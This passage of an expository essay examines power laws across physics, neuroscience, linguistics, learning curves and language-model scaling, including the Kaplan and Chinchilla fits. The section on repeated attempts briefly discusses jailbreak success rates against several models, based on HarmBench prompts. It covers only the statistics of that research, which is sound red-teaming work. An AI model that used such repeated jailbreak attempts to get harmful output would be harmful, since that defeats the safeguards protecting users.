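Theory has since become more precise, and its agreement with the shuttle experiment has worsened. In three dimensions, α = 2 − 3ν, so the shuttle result implies ν = 0.6709 ± 0.0001. Computer simulations give 0.67169 ± 0.00007. *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (Chester, Landry and colleagues, 2019) reports 0.67175 ± 0.00010 from the conformal bootstrap, which uses the symmetries of a critical point to exclude all values inconsistent with them. The paper reports a discrepancy of about eight standard deviations between theory and experiment. In *Conformal bootstrap and the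 λ-point specific heat experimental anomaly* (2020), Rychkov no longer considers a theoretical error a viable explanation, because further constraints can only shrink the allowed range. The remaining explanations are a mistake in the experiment or its analysis, or an unrecognized physical effect.

The disagreement could plausibly come from the data analysis. An earlier analysis of the same flight gave α = −0.0105 ± 0.0004, so reanalysis moved the exponent by more than five times its quoted error. The remaining gap, from −0.0127 to the predicted −0.0153, is about as large as that shift. Lipa and colleagues warned that the cost of such flights would make an independent check unlikely for a long time. The disagreement is also small, about 0.1% of ν.

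### The renormalization group

Kenneth Wilson explained the shared exponents in 1971 with a procedure called the renormalization group. It divides a material into small blocks, replaces each block with a single average part, shrinks the picture until the blocks are as small as the original parts, and repeats. Each round removes fine detail. A material at its critical point has patches of every size, so repeated averaging leads to a description that stops changing, called a fixed point. Materials that approach the same fixed point have the same exponents and form a universality class.

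A simple case needs only algebra. Cover a plane with a triangular grid of cells, and color each one black with probability p and white otherwise, independently of the rest. Then divide the grid into triangles of three cells and replace each triangle with one cell of its majority color. The new cell is black if all three were black, with probability p³, or if exactly two were, with probability 3p²(1 − p). Hence

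p′ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 1/2, so is p′, which makes 1/2 a fixed point. If p starts at 0.51, the next values are 0.515, 0.522 and 0.534, and after twelve steps the grid is almost entirely black.

Close to 1/2, each step multiplies the deviation from 1/2 by 1.5. It also shortens every length by a factor of √3, because one cell replaces three. One of these lengths is the correlation length, which here is the typical width of the largest patches of the rarer color. Multiplying the deviation by 1.5 therefore divides the correlation length by √3, so the exponent ν satisfies 1.5^ν = √3, which gives ν ≈ 1.35. The exact value for this grid is 4/3, and the estimate differs slightly because the majority rule does not always preserve which patches connect.

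Now add some detail to the material. Suppose the cells come in three kinds, black with probability 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, arranged so that every triangle contains one of each. The chance of a black majority is

0.8·0.5 + 0.5·0.2 + 0.8·0.2 − 2·0.8·0.5·0.2 = 0.5

One step erases the pattern and brings the grid to the same fixed point as before. If all three probabilities start slightly too high, the pattern makes the first step multiply the deviation by 1.68 instead of 1.5, but every later step multiplies it by about 1.5. The pattern therefore changes the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent.

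Physicists call a quantity relevant if its deviation grows under repeated averaging, as p's does, and irrelevant if its deviation shrinks toward zero, as the pattern's does. An experimenter has to tune every relevant quantity to reach the critical point. Water has two, temperature and pressure, so its critical point is a single point on a chart of temperature against pressure. Chester and colleagues explain that a symmetry in helium leaves only one relevant quantity to tune, so the superfluid transition occurs along a line of temperatures and pressures.

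Details that are irrelevant at the critical point still affect measurements made away from it. In helium, the leading correction to the power law shrinks roughly as t^0.53. If its coefficient is about 1, the correction is 9% at t = 0.01 and 0.006% at t = 10^(−8). This is why Lipa and colleagues wanted to get so close to the transition, and why a fit made too far from it gives an exponent that belongs to no universality class.

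### Data collapse

The same theory predicts how whole curves should relate to one another. Weiss's theory of magnets is a convenient example, even though its exponents are wrong. Just above the critical temperature, and in suitable units, it connects the magnetization m to the applied magnetic field h by h = t·m + m³. Each temperature has its own curve. Dividing both sides by t^(3/2) gives

h/t^(3/2) = m/t^(1/2) + (m/t^(1/2))³

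In this equation t appears only as a scale for m and h, so plotting m/t^(1/2) against h/t^(3/2) makes the curves for all temperatures coincide. For instance, m = 0.1 at t = 0.01 and m = 0.2 at t = 0.04 land on the same point. A real magnet needs different exponents and a different function on the right, but the procedure is the same.

A collapse is less likely to occur by accident than a straight line. A straight line tests one exponent, whereas a collapse requires one pair of exponents to align every curve along its full length, including the bends. Greer and Sengers fitted measurements on six fluids with equations that assume this scaling. But the test is weaker when the curves have few distinctive features, which is why the collapse of animal growth curves could not settle the metabolic exponent.

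### What a shared exponent identifies

For materials with short-range forces, the universality class depends mainly on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that becomes ordered at the transition. In an Ising magnet, that quantity is a spin that points up or down. In superfluid helium, it is an angle, which takes two components to describe.

| System | Dimensions | Components | β | ν |
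|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising model on a flat grid | 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Fluids, one-axis magnets | 3 | 1 | 0.326 | 0.630 |
| Superfluid helium | 3 | 2 | 0.349 | 0.672 |
| Iron (approximately) | 3 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Van der Waals and Weiss theories | any | any | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A β near 0.33 is therefore good evidence about a system's dimension and symmetry but no evidence about its molecules, because xenon, carbon dioxide and a grid of imaginary spins all have the same value. Some shared statistics are even less informative. *The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (Levi and Oz, 2023) found that images of turbulence, everyday photographs and pure noise all matched the same prediction for the spacing of their eigenvalues, which summarize the correlations between pixels. If neural scaling exponents also fall into universality classes, as some theorists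 propose, then a matching exponent would be weak evidence about the circuits inside a network.

Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as explanation without a mechanism. Robert Batterman has argued since the early 2000s that asking why a particular fluid behaves as it does is different from asking why so many different fluids behave alike. A calculation from the fluid's molecules could in principle answer the first question. Separate calculations for each fluid would not answer the second, because each would be full of details that could have been otherwise. In a 2014 paper, Batterman and Collin Rice argued that the Ising model explains the behavior of real fluids because the renormalization group shows that the differences between the model and the fluids are irrelevant, not because the model and fluids share a few features.

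Marc Lange objected in 2015 that this account works equally well in reverse. If belonging to the same class lets the model explain the fluid, the fluid should also explain the model, which nobody believes. Other critics reply that shared dimension and symmetry are the kind of common cause one would expect. A further dispute is whether the explanation requires an infinite system. Strictly, a correlation length can diverge only in an infinite system, and Batterman considers this idealization indispensable. Jeremy Butterfield answers that large finite systems already show the behavior approximately, and Lipa and colleagues observed it in a few centimeters of helium.

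The critics seem right that some mechanism remains in the explanation. The renormalization group starts from parts with short-range forces and a definite symmetry, and it predicts how changes to the system affect the exponents. Making a magnet into a thin enough film moves its exponents toward the two-dimensional values, while replacing xenon with carbon dioxide leaves them unchanged. This passes the test of predicting the effect of new conditions, so it is a real explanation of the exponents, even though it omits most of the microscopic mechanism. Batterman is also right that adding the omitted details would not improve it. But the explanation is the argument that those details don't affect the exponents. Without that argument, a matching exponent is much weaker evidence, as neuroscientists have found.

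### Neuronal avalanches

In 2003 John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz recorded bursts of electrical activity in rat cortex on grids of up to 60 electrodes. The number of electrodes activated in each burst followed a power law with an exponent of −3/2, up to the size of the grid. Activity at one electrode led, on average, to activity at one other. Both results fit a branching process at its critical point, where each event triggers an average of one more. Activity dies out if that average is lower and grows rapidly if it is higher. Many researchers concluded that the brain keeps itself near a critical point, perhaps because networks process information best near that point.

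However, they had no counterpart to Wilson's argument. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) note in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* that researchers have mostly been unable to carry out an analytical renormalization-group calculation for realistic cortex. They add that later studies found exponents other than −3/2, and that the value often depends on how analysts divide the recording into time bins and set the threshold for activity.

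Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, showed that power laws in neuronal avalanches do not require a critical point. They simulated a standard network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, far from any transition between its states. The network settled within milliseconds of a disturbance, whereas a critical system recovers slowly. Its avalanche sizes and durations still followed power laws, with exponents of −1.42 and −2.11, close to the critical values of −1.5 and −2. They then simulated 2,000 unconnected neurons, which fired independently and shared only a firing rate that drifted at random, and the exponents were −1.47 and −1.9.

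The duration exponent has a short derivation. Let x be the chance that the whole population is silent in a given time bin. At a fixed firing rate, an avalanche of T bins has a probability proportional to (1 − x)^T, so long ones are exponentially rare. If the rate drifts slowly, averaging over it gives, for a large population, a probability proportional to

∫₀¹ x(1 − x)^T dx = 1 / ((T + 1)(T + 2))

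For large T, this is a power law with exponent −2. The neurons do not influence one another, so they cannot be near a collective transition.

### Can stricter tests tell the two apart?

Defenders of the critical brain replied that a critical point predicts more than separate power laws. Suppose the number of avalanches of size S falls as S^(−u), the number of duration T falls as T^(−w), and average size grows as T^γ. The share of avalanches lasting longer than T then falls as T^(−(w−1)), and the share larger than S falls as S^(−(u−1)). If the longest avalanches are also the largest, these two shares must match, which requires

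γ = (w − 1) / (u − 1)

Touboul and Destexhe's simulated network failed this test, as did the unconnected neurons. The network's avalanche exponents implied γ = 2.64, but the measured value was 1.50. In the 2019 Washington University in St. Louis news release *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing*, the biologist Keith Hengen called the relation "the only true signature of criticality" so far.

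The other proposed test was data collapse, which Beggs describes in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis* (2022). For each avalanche, one plots the number of active neurons over time, divides the time axis by the avalanche's duration T and the height by T^(γ−1), and checks whether short and long avalanches have the same shape. Beggs regards a good collapse as a sign that a network is near a critical point. But avalanches in both of Touboul and Destexhe's models had already collapsed well in 2015, so this test did not separate critical from non-critical systems.

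The exponent relation held up somewhat longer as evidence of criticality. In 2021, Destexhe and Touboul reanalyzed their two models in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, using the method of a prominent experimental paper. That paper had fitted power laws only up to a cutoff, sometimes as low as 15 to 25 time bins, and had included no non-critical system as a control. With many choices of cutoff, both models now satisfied the relation.

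The cutoffs might explain this, but Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg (2024), in *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, found a more serious counterexample. They simulated 1,024 neurons with no connections to each other, driven by five slowly changing hidden inputs. The value of γ predicted from the avalanche exponents and the measured value were both 1.24 ± 0.02. This agreement did not require careful tuning of the model. With only one hidden input changing at a similar speed, the relation failed, but it held when that input changed slowly enough.

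Sipling and colleagues explain that such counterexamples are possible because the relation follows from scale invariance (the absence of any characteristic size), which can arise without a critical point. Data collapse also follows from scale invariance. Both tests can expose a false power law, but they cannot identify what caused a real one. *Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics* nevertheless treats the relation as a fairly reliable indicator of distance from criticality.

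Beggs's stronger argument is that random models lack several features of living networks. Living networks process information, their neurons act collectively, their activity is correlated over long periods, and they tend to return to their earlier statistics after a disturbance. These observations are evidence against models of unconnected neurons driven by a simple random walk. They are weaker evidence against models with slow hidden inputs, or against the alternative that Sipling and colleagues favor, in which neurons interact and draw on energy supplies that recover slowly. In simulations of such a network, power laws persisted over a more than threefold range of recovery times, which looks more like a broad phase than a single critical point.

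The dispute is still open. Hengen and the physicist Woodrow Shew reviewed 143 datasets in *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* and attributed much of the controversy to a methodological choice. Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026) report in *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality* that the visual cortex of awake mice contains overlapping subnetworks at different distances from a critical point. The subnetworks linked to arousal were the closest. These results support a role for criticality but fit poorly with a single set-point for the whole brain.

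An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts by changing the proposed cause. Sipling and colleagues suggest adding increasing doses of 2-deoxyglucose, a chemical that slows cells' energy production, to cultured neurons while recording their avalanches. If the culture is near a critical point, a small dose should replace the power law with an exponential. If it is in a broad phase sustained by slow recovery, the power law should persist across a wide range of doses.

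## Word frequencies, practice curves and repeated attempts: power laws made by mixing exponentials

Touboul and Destexhe's unconnected neurons produced a power law because their drifting firing rate mixed many exponentials. Any exponential process can produce one in the same way if its rate differs widely from case to case. Linguists and psychologists argued over versions of this explanation decades ago, and it has come up again in tests that give a language model many attempts at the same problem.

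### Miller's typing monkey

Zipf's law says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word in a text occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. The linguist George Zipf thought this reflected people's tendency to save effort. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot later derived a similar law by minimizing the average cost per unit of information.

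The psychologist George Miller's *Some Effects of Intermittent Silence* (1957) derives the same law from a hypothetical monkey typing at random. The monkey hits the space bar with probability 0.18, never twice in a row, and otherwise hits one of 26 letters with equal probability. Adding a letter to a word multiplies the number of possible words by 26. It also makes each particular word rarer by a factor of 26/0.82, or about 31.7, because the monkey has to avoid the space bar (probability 0.82) and then hit the right letter (probability 1/26).

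| Word length | Possible words | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0.0069 |
| 2 | 676 | 0.00022 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 0.0000069 |

In Miller's model, the number of possible words and the frequency of each one are both exponential in word length. A Zipf plot shows frequency against rank instead of length. Shorter words rank higher, so each extra letter multiplies the rank by about 26 and divides the frequency by 31.7. The slope on a log-log plot is −log 31.7 / log 26, or −1.06. Miller's full formula gives the word of rank r a probability of 0.11·(r + 0.54)^(−1.06). This is close to Zipf's finding that probability times rank is about 0.10 in most languages.

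The result depends little on the number of letters on the keyboard. With only three letters, which roughly mimics the redundancy of English, the exponent is −1.18, close to the −1.2 that Mandelbrot considered typical. *Two Universality Properties Associated with the Monkey Model of Zipf's Law* (2015) finds that unequal letter probabilities hardly matter either.

The monkey doesn't show that Zipf was wrong about economy of effort. Miller himself noted that random spacing is the optimal solution to Mandelbrot's problem. The monkey uses every possible short word, and uses short words most, as an efficient code would. *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019) argues on these grounds that random typing and least cost are not really separate explanations.

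Real text also differs from the monkey's in ways that the slope doesn't show. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that real word lengths are not exponentially distributed, and that real words of the same length have very different frequencies, whereas the monkey types "the" as often as "gnu". *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg, 2010) compared ten English works, from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to *Ulysses*, with random texts of the same length on vocabulary size and on the mean and spread of the ranks. The random texts did not match the real ones on any of the three measures, even when they used the letter frequencies of the book they were compared with. When all letters were equally likely, the rank plots of the random texts also fell in steps, one for each word length.

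Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg suggest that Zipf's law might be a fundamental law of language. Their tests show that English is not random typing, but they don't justify inferring a particular cause from a slope near −1, which is the inference Miller attacked. Steven Piantadosi concluded in a 2014 review, quoted in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, that the literature had mainly shown "there are many ways to derive Zipf's law".

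### The power law of practice

People get faster at a task as they practice it, quickly at first and then more slowly. Psychologists have described this with two curves:

power law: T = T_∞ + β·N^(−r)

exponential: T = T_∞ + β·e^(−rN)

where T is the time a response takes, N is the number of practice trials and T_∞ is the best time the person will ever reach. The choice matters for theories of learning. On the exponential, every trial removes the same share of the remaining excess time. On the power law that share is r/N, so the hundredth trial removes a tenth of the share that the tenth trial did, as if the ability to learn were wearing out.

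In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom compared power-law and exponential curves on 15 experiments, from motor skills to problem solving, and the power law fit better in every one. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes how the result came to be treated as a law and shaped a generation of theories. In Gordon Logan's instance theory, for example, a person answers with whichever memory of an earlier trial is retrieved first, which produces a power law.

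However, Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged over participants before fitting. Suppose each person's excess time falls as e^(−rt), where t measures practice, and the rates r differ from person to person with density e^(−r), so that the mean rate is 1. The average excess is then

∫₀^∞ e^(−r)·e^(−rt) dr = 1 / (1 + t)

which for large t is a power law with exponent −1. At t = 7 the average excess is an eighth of its starting value, but a person with the average rate has only 0.0009 of theirs left. Nearly all the remaining excess belongs to slow learners. Other spreads of rates (gamma distributions) give (1 + t)^(−a) for any positive a. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* adopts the same form for another reason, which is that a plain power law of time can give probabilities above 1 when t is small.

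Averaging exponentials produces something like a power law only if their rates differ a lot. If the rates come from a gamma distribution and vary by only about 10% around their mean, the average excess at t = 7 is 0.0012, barely distinguishable from the 0.0009 of a single exponential. So the fact that data were averaged doesn't by itself show that averaging produced the power law.

Anderson (1999), who himself modeled memory with power functions, listed the objections raised by then. R. B. Anderson (a different Anderson) and Tweney had noted in 1997 that a power law can fit an average of exponentials better than an exponential does, and Myung, Kim and Pitt had made the same point. Heathcote and Mewhort had observed that most earlier fits left out the floor T_∞, and that the exponential might fit better with it included. Rickard had argued that the power law holds only approximately, at best,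 for tasks in which people shift strategy.

In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted practice curves separately for each person in each condition, across 17 data sets. An exponential fit better than a power law for most people and conditions, and they proposed an exponential law of practice.

There were two serious objections to this result. The exponential might have fit better because it was more flexible, as it was in work on forgetting when both curves had a floor. People also sometimes start slowly while they work out what to do, and a slow start counts heavily against a power law, which falls fastest at the very beginning. To address both objections, Evans and colleagues reanalyzed the 17 data sets. They added a version of each curve that allows for a delay, and compared the curves by a measure that estimates how well each would predict data left out of the fit.

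| Best curve | Data sets |
|---|---|
| Exponential with delay | 11 |
| Exponential | 4 |
| Power law with delay | 2 |
| Power law | 0 |

Both wins for the delayed power law came from mental arithmetic, and one of them was very narrow. The check is not independent, because three of the four researchers also ran the 2000 analysis. But the power law gained little even though they changed the method in ways that should have helped it.

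The two curves also differ greatly outside the middle of the data. For one person learning a complicated sequence of key presses, the exponential gave a typical time of 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.71 seconds after unlimited practice. The power law gave 15.9 and 0.11 seconds, and 0.11 seconds is too short for anyone to type a long sequence.

Individual practice curves may not be exponential either. Evans and colleagues found that even their delayed exponential failed to fit Rickard's data, in which most practice series contained a sudden switch to a faster strategy, often with relapses. Newell and Rosenbloom had also suggested that one person's learning might combine several processes, some quick and some slow. If so, each person's curve is still a mixture, even when people are fitted separately.

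### Many attempts at one problem

In "Large Language Monkeys" (2024), Brown and colleagues gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each math or coding problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the failure rate when failures are rare, fell as a power law in the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues found the same for jailbreaks, inputs meant to make a model comply with a harmful request.

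Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this power law should be surprising. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which is exponential in k. They tested the Pythia family of small open models on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, and versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 on 159 harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and each prompt, and the power law appeared only in the average across them.

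To see where it comes from, let p vary across problems with density α·p^(α−1) between 0 and 1. When α is below 1, the problems crowd towards p = 0, where the hardest ones are. The average failure rate after k attempts is

F(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k · α·p^(α−1) dp

For large k only small values of p contribute, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). The last step, as in *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), is to substitute z = kp:

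F(k) ≈ α·k^(−α) ∫₀^∞ z^(α−1)·e^(−z) dz = Γ(α+1)·k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With α = 0.5, Γ(1.5) is 0.886, so average failure is about 0.089 at k = 100 and 0.0089 at k = 10,000. The average p in this distribution is 1/3, and a single problem with that p would survive 100 attempts with probability of about 10^(−18).

The problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. Under this density, the share of all problems with p below 1/k is exactly k^(−α), which is 10% for α = 1/2 and k = 100. Making 100 times as many attempts solves most of that 10% and leaves mostly the 1% of problems with p below 1/10,000.

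Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the exponent depends only on the density of success probabilities p near zero. Any distribution that behaves like p^(α−1) there gives a power law with exponent −α, and under mild conditions no other distribution does. A uniform distribution, for instance, gives −1. The theorem also explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues reported, in which the average failure rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct fell faster than any power law. Every prompt worked within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of very resistant prompts to slow the decline.

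The power law is therefore an artifact of averaging if it is read as a description of how a model does on any one problem. It does describe the spread of difficulty across problems, and α measures how densely the hardest problems cluster near p = 0. That spread depends on both the model and the benchmark, so the exponent does too. In the example with α = 0.5, a tenth of the problems have p below 0.01. Deleting them lowers the failure rate after 10,000 attempts from 0.0089 to less than 10^(−43), although the model is unchanged.

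It is less clear why benchmarks have this spread of difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues guess that designers deliberately choose problems across a range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to clean power laws than to messier curves. They also suggest that loss curves might be sums of terms that shrink at different rates, an idea related to theories in which loss falls as a model learns increasingly rare skills.

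### Forecasting from a few attempts

If the distribution of difficulty sets the exponent, we should be able to estimate the exponent from that distribution instead of fitting a line to the average curve. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by fitting a flexible distribution to the single-attempt success rates. They put problems with no successes in the sample into a lowest bin, and the fitted distribution had to account for the share of problems there. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the line fit's, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. The true exponent is unknown for the real data, so they could check only whether the two methods agreed when given every available attempt. The estimates roughly agreed, more closely for math than for jailbreaks.

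Several of the same researchers soon criticized this method. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) showed that the binning makes problems look harder than they are. They also criticized fitting a line to the average curve. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and a term that later becomes irrelevant may dominate the early part of the curve. Suppose that beyond k = 10 the failure rate is 1/k + 0.01/k^0.2. Around k = 10 the first term is 16 times the second, and a fitted line will have a slope close to −1. At k = 10,000 that line predicts a failure rate of roughly 0.0001, but the true rate is 0.0017, nearly all of it from the second term.

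Their own method fits a beta distribution of difficulty directly to the counts of successes and spends extra attempts on the problems that look hardest. They compared its forecasts from small samples with the results of 10,000 attempts per problem, and the forecasts were at least as accurate as the older ones in every setting they tried. Their analysis assumes that each attempt is independent of the others, so it doesn't cover a model that reads its error messages and tries something else, as coding agents now do.

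No fitting method can recover the full distribution of difficulty from a fixed number of attempts per problem. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that with n attempts per problem, the success counts determine only the first n moments of that distribution (the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, where p is a problem's success probability). Adding problems makes the estimates of those moments more precise but gives no information about the higher ones. For n = 64, the paper constructs a distribution with a finite number of difficulty levels that produces the same distribution of counts as a uniform one, so adding problems cannot distinguish the two. Yet the failure rate after k attempts falls as 1/(k + 1) under the uniform distribution and eventually falls exponentially under the other.

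They then used the public data from Brown and colleagues to calculate every failure rate at 1,000 attempts that would be compatible with the results from fewer attempts, assuming the counts were known perfectly.

| Model and benchmark | Failure at 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09–17% | 6.6–6.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
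| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K (school math) | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 71% | 50–78% | 71% |

With 16 attempts, the range for the larger model on MATH spans a factor of 2,600. With 64 attempts, the range narrows to almost nothing, but only because the calculation assumes perfect counts, which about 130 problems are too few to provide.

The GSM8K row shows the risk of assuming a smooth tail. All the failure at 1,000 attempts came from one problem out of 127, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 tries. It solved each of the others more than a fifth of the time. A beta distribution fitted to the 64-attempt counts smoothed over that problem and predicted a failure rate at least 85 times too low. A benchmark has a finite number of problems, so a power law in repeated attempts has to end. The failure rate eventually either falls exponentially, at a rate set by the hardest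 problem, or levels off because the model can never solve some problems. On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 problems had no success in 10,000 attempts.

### What statistical tests can settle

Better statistical tests would not have revealed most of these mixtures. The average 1/(1 + t) does approach a power law as t grows, so a test of its form should detect one. Tests can help determine whether the data follow a power law at all, and many well-known claims have done poorly on such tests.

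The standard procedure for distributions is the one from Clauset and colleagues that compares the real data with simulated power laws and then with rival distributions. Its maximum-likelihood estimate of the exponent, from the n values above a minimum x_min, is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

with a standard error of about (α − 1)/√n. This formula is for continuous quantities. Applied to whole numbers, such as word counts, it gave 4.46 in a test where the true value was 2.5, so counts need their own version. The procedure rejects the power law if a tenth or fewer of the simulated data sets fit worse than the real one. Even a clear pass means only that the data are consistent with a power law.

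The biggest dispute over these tests concerned networks. Since the late 1990s, physicists had described the web, protein interactions and many other networks as scale-free, meaning that the number of links per node follows a power law. A popular explanation was that new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many links. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly 1,000 networks and sorted them by strength of evidence. *Adversarial Attacks to Scale-Free Networks* (2020) lists six of their categories, from "strongest" to "non-scale-free". Only a small number of networks showed strong evidence. Even when indirect evidence counted, only 52% qualified, and 43% showed no evidence, direct or indirect. Some biological and technological networks showed stronger evidence than the rest.

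Defenders mostly answered that the standard was too strict. Voitalov and colleagues allowed departures from the power law among nodes with few links and found that scale-free networks were not rare. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) points out that part of a scale-free network is not itself strictly scale-free, so a strict test may reject a partly mapped network even when the whole network would pass. It proposes a broader definition with a correction term.

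*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) uses a method from the physics of critical points. It draws smaller networks at random from each large one and checks whether the distribution of links per node changes with size as it should in a scale-free network. Many networks passed this test. The paper also notes that the usual tests can reject a true power law because they treat data points as independent, ignoring correlations between linked nodes.

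These objections are reasonable, and Broido and Clauset's percentages probably understate how many networks have an approximate power law in the tail. But the broader definition weakens the original claim. If a power law needs to hold only among the best-connected nodes, and only after a correction, many more ways of growing a network will produce one. Evidence for preferential attachment then has to come from observing where new links form.

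## Fitting loss to model size and data: what the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves establish

Unlike linguists and network scientists, neural network researchers can train more models when they need more data. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces the fitting of power laws to neural networks back to a 1994 paper by Corinna Cortes and colleagues, which described test error as a power law in the amount of training data plus a constant. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues found that this form held over many orders of magnitude of data in machine translation, language modeling, image processing and speech recognition. Better architectures shifted the curves but didn't change their slopes, which suggested that the exponent might depend on the task rather than the network. According to *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers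 on scaling laws, later work on hybrid architectures suggested that architecture has larger effects.

### Two formulas and two recommendations

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and on up to 23 billion tokens. They fitted the loss with

L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^(α_D)

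where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are fitted constants. This formula has no floor, so the loss goes to zero as N and D grow without limit.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used a simpler formula, which Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues had proposed in 2019:

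L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Developers mainly wanted to know how to divide a compute budget C between size and data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so a 1% larger model has to train on about 1% less data. The larger model lowers the size term by α%, and the smaller data set raises the data term by β%. At the best division these changes cancel, so

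α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

N^α and D^β therefore grow in proportion to each other as the budget grows. Combining this with the budget constraint gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)), and the loss above the floor falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

Kaplan's team concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann's team concluded that it grows as C^0.5. Under the first rule, 100 times the compute should go to a model 29 times larger, trained on 3.5 times as much data. Under the second, model size and data should each grow tenfold. The first rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann's team used the second to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter. Chinchilla outperformed larger models trained with similar compute, and developers shifted toward smaller models and more data.

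### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann's team suspected the learning-rate schedule, but two groups showed in 2024 that most of the disagreement had other causes. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of it to how each team counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers. Embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters in smaller models, where they can outnumber all the others. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with a million non-embedding parameters has 4.7 million embedding parameters, or 83% of the total. With a billion non-embedding parameters, the share is under 5%.

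Leaving out the embeddings changes the exponent because they grow more slowly than the rest of the network. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of embedding parameters is proportional to the width and the number of other parameters to its cube. In the smallest models, the total is nearly proportional to the cube root of the non-embedding count, so the size term falls with exponent α/3 instead of α. With corrected constants for the Chinchilla formula, replacing α with α/3 in β/(α+β) gives 0.76, while the original expression, which applies to very large models, gives 0.51. The relationship is not a power law over the sizes Kaplan's team used, but Pearce and Song fitted one to simulated runs and got 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the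 embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, worked at about the scale of Kaplan's experiments. They first reproduced the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's team had found before correcting for batch size (the amount of text processed per update), then changed one thing at a time. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a web-text data set. R² is the share of variation the fitted line accounts for.

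| Set-up | Exponent for model size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

Warmup is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan's team used the same long warmup, about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Small models reached their best stopping point before the warmup ended or soon after, so they needed more data than they would have with a shorter one. This made the best amount of data appear to grow slowly with compute, and the best model size appear to grow quickly.

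Learning-rate decay, the suspect that Hoffmann's team had named, moved the exponent by only 0.03. Porian and colleagues reached 0.497 without any decay.

Pearce and Song attribute nearly all of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents to parameter counting, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments, counting the last layer closes only part of it. Porian and colleagues' account seems better supported because their experiments used about a thousand times more compute and varied the warmup, which Pearce and Song did not examine. Both groups attribute the exponent of 0.73 to the way Kaplan's team counted and trained.

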